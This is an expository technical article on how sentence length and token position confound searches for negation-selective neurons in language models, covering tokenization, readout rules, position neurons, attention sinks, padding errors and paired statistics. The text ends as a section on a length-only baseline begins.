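# Sentence length as a confound in the search for negation neurons

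## How neuron selectivity for negation is measured, and why negated sentences are longer

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do this it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what individual numbers respond to. Negation is an obvious thing to look for because it is common, it reverses the meaning of a sentence, and models still get it wrong. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negation to questions that models had answered correctly. The models repeated their old answer in 37 to 71% of cases, for example answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?"

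A negation neuron, if one exists, would be a single unit whose value shifts consistently when a sentence is negated. Researchers usually look for one by running affirmative and negated sentences through the model and comparing the unit's values. But negating an English sentence usually makes it longer, so a unit that tracks only sentence length or position in the text will also differ between the two groups and can be mistaken for a negation neuron.

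### Tokens, neurons and readout rules

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use because it is small, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its tokenizer works in two steps, shown in the commented code of DagsHub's *bpe.py*. First, a fixed pattern splits the text into chunks, each of which is a run of letters with the space before it, a run of digits or a run of punctuation. A few endings with an apostrophe, such as "'s", "'m" and "'t", become separate chunks. Then byte-pair encoding joins characters within each chunk, following a list of 50,000 merges.

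Byte-pair encoding builds its list of tokens by repeatedly replacing the most frequent neighbouring pair of symbols in a body of text with a new symbol. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) works through the string "aaabdaaabac", which three rounds of merging shorten from 11 symbols to 5. Frequent words therefore tend to become single tokens, while rare words stay split into several. In the DagsHub example, "Karpathy" becomes three tokens.

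"The door is open." has five tokens in GPT-2: "The", " door", " is", " open" and the full stop. "The door is not open." has six. These two sentences are the running example from here on. (Some models place a start marker before every text, which adds one to both counts and leaves the difference as it was.)

The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (or MLP), which processes each token separately. A neuron is one coordinate of a hidden layer, usually in the feed-forward part, and its value at a given token is its activation. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, or 36,864 in all. Each neuron has five activations for the first door sentence and six for the second. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls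 of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, instead use "neuron" for each of the 768 coordinates of the vector that represents a word at a given layer.

To compare a neuron's response to two sentences, a researcher needs one number per sentence, which a readout rule calculates from the neuron's activations on the tokens. Suppose the activations on "The door is open." are 0.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. A last-token rule gives 0.3, the mean gives 0.2 and the maximum gives 0.4. The last token is a popular choice for models like GPT-2 because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last has access to the whole sentence. The model also predicts the next token from that position, which is why Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measure the model's output only there in *How Language Models Process Negation*. Antverg and Belinkov use averaging for words that the tokenizer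 has split into pieces, so that each word has one value per neuron.

### A basic selectivity experiment

The experiment starts from a contrast set, two groups of sentences meant to differ only in the property under study, here polarity (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated). The most closely matched contrast sets consist of minimal pairs, in which the smallest possible edit changes the polarity. The door sentences are such a pair, and the inserted "not" is the negation cue.

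The researcher collects some hundreds of pairs, runs each sentence through the model and stores the activation of every neuron at every token. The readout rule then reduces this to a table with one row per sentence and one column per neuron. For each column the researcher computes a score for how far the negated rows differ from the affirmative ones, and sorts the neurons by the size of that score. The neurons at the top are the candidates, and the usual description of them is that they are selective for negation: their activation differs consistently between the two conditions. (Antverg and Belinkov use "selectivity" for something else, namely how much better a classifier does on real labels than on random ones. Anyone reading across this literature will run into both senses.)

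Four scores are common. Write $N_i$ for a neuron's value on the negated sentence of pair $i$, $A_i$ for its value on the affirmative one, and $D_i = N_i - A_i$ for the difference, with $n$ pairs in total. The mean difference is

$$\bar D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(N_i - A_i) = \bar N - \bar A .$$

Antverg and Belinkov's Probeless method ranks neurons in essentially this way. It averages each neuron's activations for each label, takes the absolute difference between the averages and sorts the neurons by that difference. The method is fast and needs no trained classifier, but it favors neurons with large activations in general, because these also tend to have large differences.

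The standardised difference corrects for this by dividing by the spread of the values within each condition, where $s_N$ and $s_A$ are the two standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\bar N - \bar A}{\sqrt{(s_N^2 + s_A^2)/2}} .$$

The paired t statistic divides by the spread of the differences instead, and takes the number of pairs into account:

$$t = \frac{\bar D}{s_D/\sqrt{n}} ,$$

where $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the $D_i$. It is large when the difference is about the same in every pair, even if the sentences themselves vary a lot.

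The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, uses only the order of the values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen negated sentence has a higher value than a randomly chosen affirmative one, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[N_i > A_k] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[N_i = A_k]\right).$$

A value of 0.5 means the neuron does not separate the conditions. Values of 1 and 0 both mean it separates them perfectly, but in opposite directions.

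Some studies also measure how much each neuron affects the output. Yoon and colleagues multiply each neuron's change in activation by the gradient of the model's preference for the new answer over the old one, which favours neurons whose change affects that preference. The change in activation is still the difference between a negated prompt and its shorter original.

None of these scores shows why a neuron's activation differs between affirmative and negated sentences. Consider a hypothetical neuron whose value is 0.1 times the number of tokens in the sentence, regardless of meaning. For four affirmative sentences of 5, 6, 7 and 8 tokens, and four negated partners with one extra token each, the mean difference is 0.1, $d$ is 0.77 and the AUC is 0.72. These scores would make it a reasonable candidate for a negation neuron. The paired t has no finite value, because the difference is exactly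 0.1 in every pair and $s_D$ is therefore zero. A real neuron would be noisier, but with the same mean difference, $s_D = 0.05$ and a hundred pairs, t would still be 20.

Pairing is normally good practice because it removes differences in topic and vocabulary that would otherwise blur the comparison. Here it also removes variation that would have partly hidden the effect of length. The problem is worse when all the sentences in each group have the same length. If every affirmative sentence has five tokens, like the door sentence, and every negated one has six, the invented neuron reaches an AUC of 1.

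Inspecting the top candidates by hand helps, though a neuron's label can mislead. For example, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron with one set of input weights that detects "contexts involving negation/polarity". Its highest activations (around +2.8) come from program code with comparison operators and from formal text about positive and negative quantities. One of its lowest, −4.53, comes from a sentence that does contain a negation, beginning "Still, it wasn't until 1817", but the word "until" explains that activation.

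### What each form of negation adds to the token count

How much negation lengthens a sentence depends on the cue. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) sorts cues into single words, expressions of several words, and affixes such as the "im-" in "impossible". These three types affect token counts quite differently. The table gives counts for GPT-2's tokenizer, including the full stop.

| Cue | Affirmative sentence | Tokens | Negated sentence | Tokens | Added |
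|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | The door is open. | 5 | The door is not open. | 6 | 1 |
| isn't | The door is open. | 5 | The door isn't open. | 6 | 1 |
| never | The door is open. | 5 | The door is never open. | 6 | 1 |
| by no means | The door is open. | 5 | The door is by no means open. | 8 | 3 |
| does not | The door opens. | 4 | The door does not open. | 6 | 2 |
| cannot | The door can open. | 5 | The door cannot open. | 5 | 0 |
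| impossible | The task is possible. | 5 | The task is impossible. | 5 | 0 |

The counts follow from the splitting pattern and GPT-2's vocabulary, which has a single entry for each whole word in these sentences, including its leading space. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* explains how to run the same check on other sentences and compare tokenizers.

Contractions need the most care. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "isn't" into " isn" and "'t", so the contraction has fewer letters than "is not" but the same number of tokens. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of model components, lists a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that a user described as responding to " don", " doesn", " isn" and similar tokens, and another in layer 6 for the part before the apostrophe in "hadn't" and "wasn't". If the readout is the maximum activation, such a neuron could score high on pairs built with "isn't"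 and not respond to pairs built with "never".

The type of apostrophe also affects the token count. Karpathy and Turgutlu point out that the pattern recognises only straight apostrophes. The curly apostrophe that word processors insert becomes a separate chunk, so "isn’t" takes at least three tokens, while "isn't" takes two. A contrast set pasted together from several documents can contain both kinds.

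Token counts can also differ between models, so the relevant count is the one from the tokenizer of the model under study. In the copy of OpenAI's splitting rules hosted by Glama, the gpt2 and cl100k_base encodings both split off the "'t" in a contraction. The newer o200k_base keeps it in the same chunk as the word, so the whole contraction can become one token. When it does, replacing "is" with "isn't" in "The door is open" doesn't make the sentence longer.

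Negating with an affix avoids the length difference for common words such as "possible" and "impossible", which are one token each. But Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting subword tokenization*, ran tokenizers on a lexicon of 2,089 words with negative affixes and found that even the best ones kept the affix as a separate token only up to 75% of the time. Most failures put the affix inside a larger token, as when GPT-2 splits "anticlinal" into "antic", "l" and "inal". The length difference within an affixal pair therefore varies from word to word, and often no token corresponds to the negation cue, which makes it harder to say where in the sentence a neuron should respond.

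### The confound

A confound is a property that varies along with the one being studied and could produce the same result. In the door pair, the token count changes along with polarity. The tokens after the cue also move one place later, " open" from fourth to fifth and the full stop from fifth to sixth.

A simple model makes the problem exact. Suppose a neuron's value on a sentence is a baseline, plus an amount $\beta_P$ if the sentence is negated, plus an amount $\beta_L$ for every token. If each negated sentence has $\Delta L$ more tokens than its partner, the expected difference within a pair is

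$$\mathbb{E}[D_i] = \beta_P + \beta_L\,\Delta L .$$

If $\Delta L = 1$ for every pair, a neuron that responds only to negation ($\beta_P = 0.1$, $\beta_L = 0$) gives the same differences as one that responds only to length ($\beta_P = 0$, $\beta_L = 0.1$). When every negated sentence is longer by the same amount, the paired contrast measures only the sum of the negation and length effects.

Collecting more pairs makes the estimate of the sum more precise but does not separate its two parts. Stricter significance thresholds do not separate them either. They are useful when testing 36,864 neurons at once because they guard against chance differences, but a response to length is a real difference and will still pass them. If the affirmative sentences vary in length, that variation contains some information about $\beta_L$. Using it requires assuming that an extra adjective lengthens a sentence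 in the same way as an extra "not", and a single template of fixed length has no variation to use.

How much this matters depends on whether models contain neurons with a sizeable $\beta_L$, and there is good reason to expect that they do. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) cites two 2016 papers that analysed specific length neurons in earlier kinds of networks. Newer models have position neurons, whose activation depends more on a token's position than on which token it is.

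### Where the sentence pairs come from

Affirmative-negated pairs are older than language models. In 1983 Fischler and colleagues measured the N400 in people reading sentences such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a bird", each with a counterpart ending in "tree". The N400 is an electrical brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word that reflects how well the word fits its context. It indicated a better fit for "bird" than for "tree" in both the affirmative and the negated sentences, even though "bird" makes the negated sentence false.

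Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, used this material to test BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, and found it insensitive to the negation in the test sentences. Ettinger generated 72 sentences from the original lists of nouns and added 16 items from a 2008 study by Nieuwland and Kuperberg. That study compared natural sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting is (not) very (difficult/easy)", with less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are (not) very (good/bad)".

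Length did not confound either study, because both compared two endings of the same context. "A robin is not a bird" and "A robin is not a tree" have the same number of words, and Ettinger kept only target words that are single tokens for BERT. A search for negation neurons instead compares "A robin is a bird" with "A robin is not a bird", which is one word longer.

Recent studies of the mechanisms behind negation still build most of their pairs by inserting a cue. Zhou and colleagues use prompts that differ only by an inserted cue. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) likewise changes only the cue in 12,000 pairs, using seven forms of negation. Keeping the other words the same rules out differences in topic and vocabulary, but most of the cues still increase the token count, with "cannot" the exception in the table above.

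## How extra tokens change a neuron's measured activation

Inserting "not" can change a neuron's score in two ways unrelated to meaning. First, it can change the activations, because the words after "not" move one position later and have one more token to attend to. Second, even if the activations of the original tokens stay the same, the readout rule can return a different score because it now summarises six values instead of five. The size of each effect depends on the rule, and a neuron that looks selective for negation under one rule may not under another.

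### Length and the kinds of position

Negating the door sentence makes it longer and can also change a word's position counted from the start or its distance from the end. It also introduces a cue, so each word now has a distance from that cue. The table tracks each token from the affirmative to the negated sentence.

| Token | Position from the start | Tokens left before the end | Distance from "not" |
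|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 → 1 | 4 → 5 | none → 3 before |
| door | 2 → 2 | 3 → 4 | none → 2 before |
| is | 3 → 3 | 2 → 3 | none → 1 before |
| not | none → 4 | none → 2 | none → 0 |
| open | 4 → 5 | 1 → 1 | none → 1 after |
| . | 5 → 6 | 0 → 0 | none → 2 after |

Adding "not" to a sentence leaves the words before it in the same position but further from the end. The words after it are further from the start but the same distance from the end. An affirmative sentence has no negation cue, so distance from the cue is undefined there and can't be matched by rewording. A neuron whose activation depends on that distance is therefore responding to the cue.

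In a model like GPT-2, whose tokens attend only backwards, "The", " door" and " is" have the same activations in both sentences. Before the final token, a neuron's activation can reflect at most a prediction of the total length, or of the distance to the end, based on the words so far. At the final token, the activation can reflect the actual total length, which equals the absolute position there. In bidirectional models such as BERT, an inserted "not" can change the activations on every word.

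A test sentence may also appear in the middle of a longer text, where a token's position in the text differs from its position in the sentence. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found signals for both positions in Google's Gemma 2 2B. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, or latents. For each latent that was active on more than a tenth of tokens, they correlated its strength with the distance from the last full stop, from the last newline and from the start of the input. Each distance had its own group of latents with rank correlations above 0.4 in absolute value. The latents for sentence and paragraph position were most common before layer 10, while those for position in the whole input occurred throughout the model.

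Inserting "not" raises all three distances by one for the words after it. Adding one token of earlier text before the affirmative sentence would give its full stop the same position as the negated sentence's full stop, counting from the start of the input, but their positions would still differ by one token counting from the start of the sentence.

Length can also be measured in characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, and found that the model adds up the lengths of its tokens to keep a running count of characters. The words "can" and "cannot" differ by three in such a count, although each is a single token in GPT-2.

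### The last token and position neurons

With the last-token rule, the researcher compares a full stop at position 5 with a full stop at position 6. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector before the first layer. The two full stops are therefore different inputs, and the activation of a neuron that depends on position will differ between them even if "not" has no influence on it.

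Researchers found neurons of this kind well before the current generation of models. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) examined recurrent translation networks and found one neuron in which position in the sentence explained 92% of the variance in activation, while the identity of the word explained 10%.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for them in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and, like GPT-2, absolute position encoding. A feed-forward neuron in OPT is either at zero or above it, so "active" has a clear meaning. They ran texts that filled all 2,048 positions (from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and program code) and recorded how often each neuron was active at each position. From these frequencies they calculated the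 mutual information between activation and position:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

Here $T$ is 2,048, $f_p$ is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position $p$, and $f$ is the same share taken over all positions. The result is zero for a neuron that is active equally often at every position. Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if it scored above 0.05.

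Some of the neurons above that line were on within certain ranges of positions and off everywhere else, regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons had ranges that were shifted copies of one another and together covered every position. Neurons that switch on and off repeatedly were the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters but were absent from the larger ones, where the dependence on position was less exact. Voita and colleagues also trained a 125-million-parameter model without a position encoding, and it still developed neurons that were on before some point in the text and off after it, or the reverse.

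In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied the same measure to replications of GPT-2 and found a similar variety of position neurons, concentrated in layers 0 to 2. A supposed negation neuron in one of those layers is especially suspect if it was found with the last-token rule and pairs of unequal length.

The threshold of 0.05 is a poor guide to which neurons will cause trouble, because it summarises 2,048 positions and a negation experiment may use ten. A neuron that is on for the first 1,000 positions and off for the rest scores about 0.69 with natural logarithms, yet it has the same activation at positions 5 and 6. A neuron that is on only at positions 1 to 5 scores 0.017, well below the threshold, but it would still separate every five-token affirmative sentence from every six-token negated one. (To reach 0.05, it would have to stay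 on for 18 positions.) Voita and colleagues began their search after noticing similar neurons, which never activated beyond the first few tokens. What matters for a negation experiment is the difference in activation between the positions of the two sentences' final tokens.

### Models with rotary position encoding

Most open models since then have no learned position vectors. The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) lists rotary encoding for Llama, PaLM and Gemma, and no explicit encoding for the recent Kimi K3, which gets its sensitivity to order from other parts of its design.

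Rotary encoding acts inside attention. To decide how much one token attends to another, the model takes the inner product of a query vector from the first and a key vector from the second. Rotary encoding first turns both vectors by angles that grow with their positions. If $R(m)$ is the rotation for position $m$, then

$$\big(R(m)\,q\big)^{\top}\big(R(n)\,k\big) = q^{\top}R(n-m)\,k ,$$

so the result depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on where the pair stands. Moving " open" and the full stop one place later leaves the distance between them unchanged. On this account, position neurons ought to be rare in rotary models.

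In models that read in both directions, rotary encoding seems to have roughly that effect. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) compared versions of one such model by trying to predict each token's position from its hidden state. The prediction explained up to 99% of the variance in position with absolute encoding, and between 6% and 32% with rotary encoding, depending on the layer.

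Models that generate text are different, because their tokens attend only backwards. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, show how this brings absolute position back. Suppose the score between two tokens depends only on their distance, through some function $f$. Counting positions from 0, the attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

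$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp f(i-j)}{\sum_{d=0}^{i}\exp f(d)} .$$

The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator has $i+1$ terms, so it grows with the position of the attending token. Its proportional growth is fastest at the start of the text. The first token is a second source of dependence on position. It attends only to itself, so its activations are the same in every text that begins with it, and later tokens attend to it as a fixed reference.

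Ruscio and colleagues measured the result on 256-token stretches of Wikipedia. For each attention head, they first fit the attention scores as flexibly as possible using distance alone, then calculated how much more of the variance absolute position explained. The averages over heads were as follows.

| Position of the attending token (from 0) | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
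| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.254 | 0.313 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.070 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Short test sentences lie almost entirely in the first two rows, where the dependence on position is strongest. When Ruscio and colleagues let tokens attend in both directions, which gives every token the same number of terms in the denominator, the effect at positions 0–4 fell by 49 to 80%. The content of the text hardly mattered, since random tokens in Llama gave about the same average as real sentences.

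The last-token effect is probably weaker in rotary models than in GPT-2 far into a long text, but there is little reason to assume so for sentences of five or ten tokens at the start of the input. The evidence is indirect, since Ruscio and colleagues measured attention scores without tracing their effect on feed-forward neurons, and *Give it Space!* tested whole hidden states. The position latents in Gemma 2 2B show that a rotary model can carry a usable signal of position, though a latent is a direction across many coordinates and not a single neuron. Comparing feed-forward neurons at neighbouring early positions, in rotary and absolute models of similar size, would show whether the effect differs. Until someone does this, researchers working with Llama or Qwen should measure position effects in the model they are using and not assume that rotary encoding prevents them.

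### Attention spread over more tokens

A token's attention weights add up to 1, so any attention given to the extra token "not" also leaves less for the other tokens. If the full stop attended equally to every token, each original token's share would fall from 1/5 to 1/6.

Real attention is far from equal, because models have attention sinks. These are tokens, usually the first in the text, that receive a large share of attention although they carry little relevant information. The usual explanation is that the weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to fetch still has to put its weight somewhere. In one of the GPT-2 Medium replications that Gurnee and colleagues (2024) examined, the median head's output from the start marker was 19.4 times smaller than its average output from other tokens, so attending to the marker nearly switches the head off.

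Attention sinks limit how much an extra token dilutes the attention given to the others. In the negation prompts of Zhou and colleagues, the last token gave between 64% and 80% of its attention to the first token and itself, averaged over all heads and layers in six models. The affirmative door sentence has six tokens, including a start marker. If its last token divided attention the same way, and the four tokens in between shared the rest equally, one more token like those four would reduce every existing share by 5 to 8%. The reduction would be 14% if all six tokens received equal attention. Some individual heads may attend more broadly than the averages suggest, and neurons that depend on those heads would be affected more.

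Evidence that extra tokens alone can move feed-forward activations comes from a more extreme case. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, inserted long strings of slashes between the system prompt (the model's general instructions) and a mathematics question. The slashes each attracted little attention, but together they enlarged the denominator and lowered the attention to the original words. The attention output for a word became roughly

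$$\text{new output} = \lambda \cdot \text{old output} + \text{shift},$$

with $\lambda$ below 1 and the shift in much the same direction for each word. In the first feed-forward layer, fewer activations were close to zero and more were large. Accuracy rose a little too, for example from 72.3 to 74.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of school competition problems. A single "not" is a much smaller intervention than a long string of slashes, and the slashes also moved the question to later positions, so the size of the change does not carry over to a minimal pair.

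Dilution makes a negation experiment harder to interpret because attention to "not" both reduces the weight on the original words and carries information about the negation to the end of the sentence. Any other inserted word would reduce that weight similarly but carry different information.

### The mean and the first token

Averaging over tokens adds a problem that needs no change in any activation. Suppose a neuron has the value 50 on the first token and 0 on all others. Its mean over five tokens is 10, and over six tokens it is 8.33. In general, if the first token has the value $F$ and the others average $b$, the mean over $n$ tokens is

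$$b + \frac{F-b}{n},$$

and one more token with the value $b$ lowers it by $(F-b)/(n(n+1))$. The drop shrinks quickly with length. It is 1.67 for a five-token sentence and 0.12 for one with twenty tokens, so the short template sentences common in negation research are the worst case.

This can also reverse the sign of a real response. If the same neuron rises to 3 on the token "not", the mean for the negated sentence is 53/6, or 8.83, which is still below 10. A ranking by mean difference would list the neuron as one that negation suppresses.

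If a neuron's activation depends on position, an extra token changes its mean activation less than its last-token activation. For example, if the activation is 0.1 times the position, the extra token in the door sentence raises the last-token value from 0.5 to 0.6 and the mean from 0.30 to 0.35. Averaging halves the position effect but introduces the first-token effect, which may be much larger.

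A value of 50 on the first token is plausible because first tokens do have extreme values. In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-3B, Ruscio and colleagues found that the vector at the first position had a norm (size) of about 593, roughly 14 times what is typical at later positions. It was the same in all eight prompts they compared. In GPT-2 Small, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports first-position norms more than ten times those of other positions, except in the early layers and the last layer.

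Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how these values arise in Llama and Qwen models. Since the first token can attend only to itself, attention at that position multiplies its vector by the same matrix in every text. This pushes almost any token towards one direction. One or two early feed-forward blocks respond very strongly to that direction, roughly with the square of the input, and write huge values into a few coordinates. Every later layer adds its output to the same running vector, so the huge values stay until blocks near the end of the model add opposite ones. They placed each vocabulary item at the first position in seven models, and in every model at least 98% of the items produced such a spike. The same items rarely did so at later positions. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) narrows the trigger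 to a single coordinate of the input to the block that creates the spike.

Spikes and attention sinks usually occur on the same tokens, but a model can have sinks without large spikes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced the normalisation step in a model they had trained, which cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 153, while their measure of attention sinks rose from 46% to 61%. Researchers still dispute why training produces either of them. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reviews several proposals. One is that sinks keep the representations of different tokens from blending as they pass through the layers. Another is that large values at the first position dampen the training signal that would otherwise build up there.

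The effect of the spikes depends on what a study means by "neuron". Antverg and Belinkov use the word for coordinates of the vector that passes from layer to layer. The spikes occur in such coordinates and can strongly affect a mean over them. Feed-forward neurons receive a normalised version of that vector, which limits the size of the spike. Their input at the first position is almost constant and differs from the input at most other positions. Some respond to it strongly, and Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons in their GPT-2 replications that activate for the start of the text.

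Leaving the first token out of the average removes most of this problem. If both sentences begin with the same token, the neuron's activation there can't depend on a later "not", so excluding it loses no information about negation. This does not help when the negation word comes first, as in "No door is open", unless a start marker precedes it.

Full stops need a separate check because they can develop the same spikes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this happens to full stops and newlines because early attention heads make them attend mostly to themselves. A spiking full stop would add a second large value that averaging would dilute. It would also make a last-token readout less reliable, since spiking tokens are nearly alike after normalisation, which could hide a real response to negation.

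### The maximum

The maximum has no divisor, but a sixth token is a sixth chance of a high value. If a neuron's activations were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected maximum would be

$$\mathbb{E}[M_n] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx ,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution. This gives 1.16 for five draws and 1.27 for six. As with the mean, the effect fades with length: going from 20 to 21 draws adds only about 0.02.

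A difference of 0.10 is small next to the variation between sentences, where the standard deviation of the maximum is about 0.65. If the two groups contained unrelated sentences, the AUC would be 6/11, or about 0.55. The difference is much easier to detect in minimal pairs. If the five shared tokens keep their activations and the new token's activation is another draw from the same distribution, the maximum rises in one pair out of six and stays the same in the rest. A hundred pairs would give about 17 increases and no decreases, which any paired test would treat as very strong evidence of a difference, even though the neuron responds to nothing in the text. The one-in-six figure holds for any continuous distribution, not only the normal.

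Many neurons are inactive on most tokens and occasionally very active. For these neurons, the chance of at least one strong activation is a better measure. If a neuron fires on 5% of tokens at random, that chance is 22.6% for a five-token sentence and 26.5% for a six-token one.

If activation rises with position, the maximum falls on the last token and includes the whole position effect. If activation declines with position, the maximum stays on the first token, and the extra word makes no difference. A first-token spike can hide a real response to negation, which is the opposite of the error it causes under the mean. The maximum is 50 in both sentences, so the neuron appears not to respond to negation even if its activation on "not" is 3. Dropping the first token before taking the maximum helps here too.

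### Padding

Padding added by the software is another source of error. To run several sentences at once, a program puts them in a table with one row per sentence and fills the shorter rows with padding tokens until all rows have the same width. An attention mask marks which tokens are real. Affirmative sentences usually get more padding than their negated partners because they are shorter. If padding is included in the measurement by mistake, this difference in length creates a difference in measured activation between the conditions.

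One such mistake is to average over the whole row. In a table eight tokens wide, the affirmative door sentence has three padding tokens and the negated one has two. A neuron that gives 0 on every word and 1 on padding would have means of 0.375 and 0.25. Setting the padding values to zero but still dividing by eight does not solve this. It happens to cancel the first-token effect, but a neuron with a steady 0.4 on every word would then have means of 0.25 and 0.30. The correct divisor is the number of real tokens.

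The last-token rule can cause a larger error if the padding is on the right and the code reads the final column, because it then reads a padding token for every sentence shorter than the table's width. If the table contains only the door pair, the "last token" is padding in the affirmative sentence and the full stop in the negated one. A large share of the model's neurons could then appear selective for negation.

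A missing attention mask changes the activations themselves. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, point out that if the mask is left out in the widely used Hugging Face library, the model treats padding as real input. They deliberately reproduced this mistake in ten Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, placing between 1 and 128 padding tokens before each prompt and comparing the activations with those for the unpadded prompt. The similarity dropped most in the two Llama 2 models and two small Qwen models, and changed little in the Gemma models.

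The side of the padding matters for this error. In a model whose tokens attend only backwards, padding on the right can't influence the words before it, but padding on the left can influence the words after it and may also shift their positions. If the program numbers columns instead of real tokens, the words of the shorter sentence move one place later, and the two full stops of the door pair end up at the same position. That would hide the last-token effect and create a difference at "The", " door" and " is", which should have identical activations in both sentences. If the activations at those three words differ within a pair by more than rounding error, the padding or the position numbering is wrong. To catch the readout mistakes as well, the researcher can run a few sentences singly, without padding, and compare the results with the full table.

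## Checking an existing set of sentences for a length effect

Once the padding and position numbering are correct, any remaining length effect comes from the sentences and the model. A researcher with a finished contrast set and a list of candidate neurons can check for this effect without writing new sentences. The researcher first counts the tokens in each sentence and tests how well the counts alone predict polarity. The researcher then measures how steeply each candidate's activation changes with length among affirmative sentences, and checks whether the candidate still separates negated from affirmative sentences of equal length.

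### A neuron that responds only to length

It helps to try these checks first on a neuron whose behavior is known. Suppose a neuron's last-token activation is 0.2 times the token's position, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Meaning has no effect on it. (The figures for this neuron are expected values, and a simulation would scatter around them.)

If every affirmative sentence has five tokens and every negated one has six, like the door pair, the two averages are 1.0 and 1.2. The mean difference is 0.2 and the standardised difference $d$ is 0.2/0.1, or 2.0. The difference between two random sentences, one from each group, has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{2}$, so

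$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2}{0.1\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.92 .$$

Most researchers would put a neuron with these scores near the top of their list.

Real contrast sets usually vary more in length. Take 40 minimal pairs, with five affirmative sentences at each length from 5 to 12 tokens and one extra token in each negated partner. The neuron's average activation now ranges from 1.0 to 2.4 among the affirmative sentences alone. This spread lowers $d$ to about 0.4 and the AUC to 0.61, and a t test that ignored the pairing would give about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The paired test gives

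$$t = \frac{0.2}{0.1\sqrt{2}/\sqrt{40}} \approx 8.9 .$$

Pairing the sentences makes the neuron look far more convincing because subtraction cancels the effect of the length they share but leaves the extra token's effect of 0.2 in every difference.

### Counting tokens and comparing the groups

The token counts should preferably come from the run that produced the activations, so that they reflect the model's own tokenizer, include any start marker and exclude padding. If the sentence follows other text, the researcher also needs the position of its last token in the whole input.

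*Meaning Contracts* (2026), a study of how a model's representation of a sentence moves as the wording becomes more specific, reports counts in this way. It gives the mean number of tokens at each of five levels, using the tokenizers of four models. In the main set, the mean grew from 10.5 to 11.1 for Pythia and from 11.4 to 11.8 for Llama. Across all sets, it grew by between 0.2 and 0.8 tokens, and the paper concludes that length can't account for its results.

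That may be right for the large-scale geometry it studied, but the same argument would be unsafe for single neurons. If only half of the 40 pairs gained a token, the mean difference in length would be half a token, and the invented neuron would still have a paired t of about 3.7. The effect of a length difference depends on how large the neuron's response to one token is compared with its noise, which can't be determined from token counts alone.

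Two sets of sentences with the same mean length can still have differently shaped length distributions, so the next step is to plot both distributions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence summarizes the difference in a single number, which is zero when the distributions are identical. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) used it to compare the sentence lengths of different grammar datasets. The paper found that probe accuracy across datasets correlated with measures of length and word overlap at the critical part of the sentence and at the end, but not before the critical part.

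For paired sentences, the researcher also needs a table of the length differences within pairs. In the 40-pair example, the affirmative sentences range in length from 5 to 12 and the negated ones from 6 to 13, so 35 of the 40 sentences in each group fall within the shared range. A histogram would show the two groups largely overlapping, even though every negated sentence is longer than its partner.

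### The length-only baseline

A length-only baseline is a classifier that predicts polarity from token count alone. Its score shows how well a neuron could separate the conditions just by tracking length.

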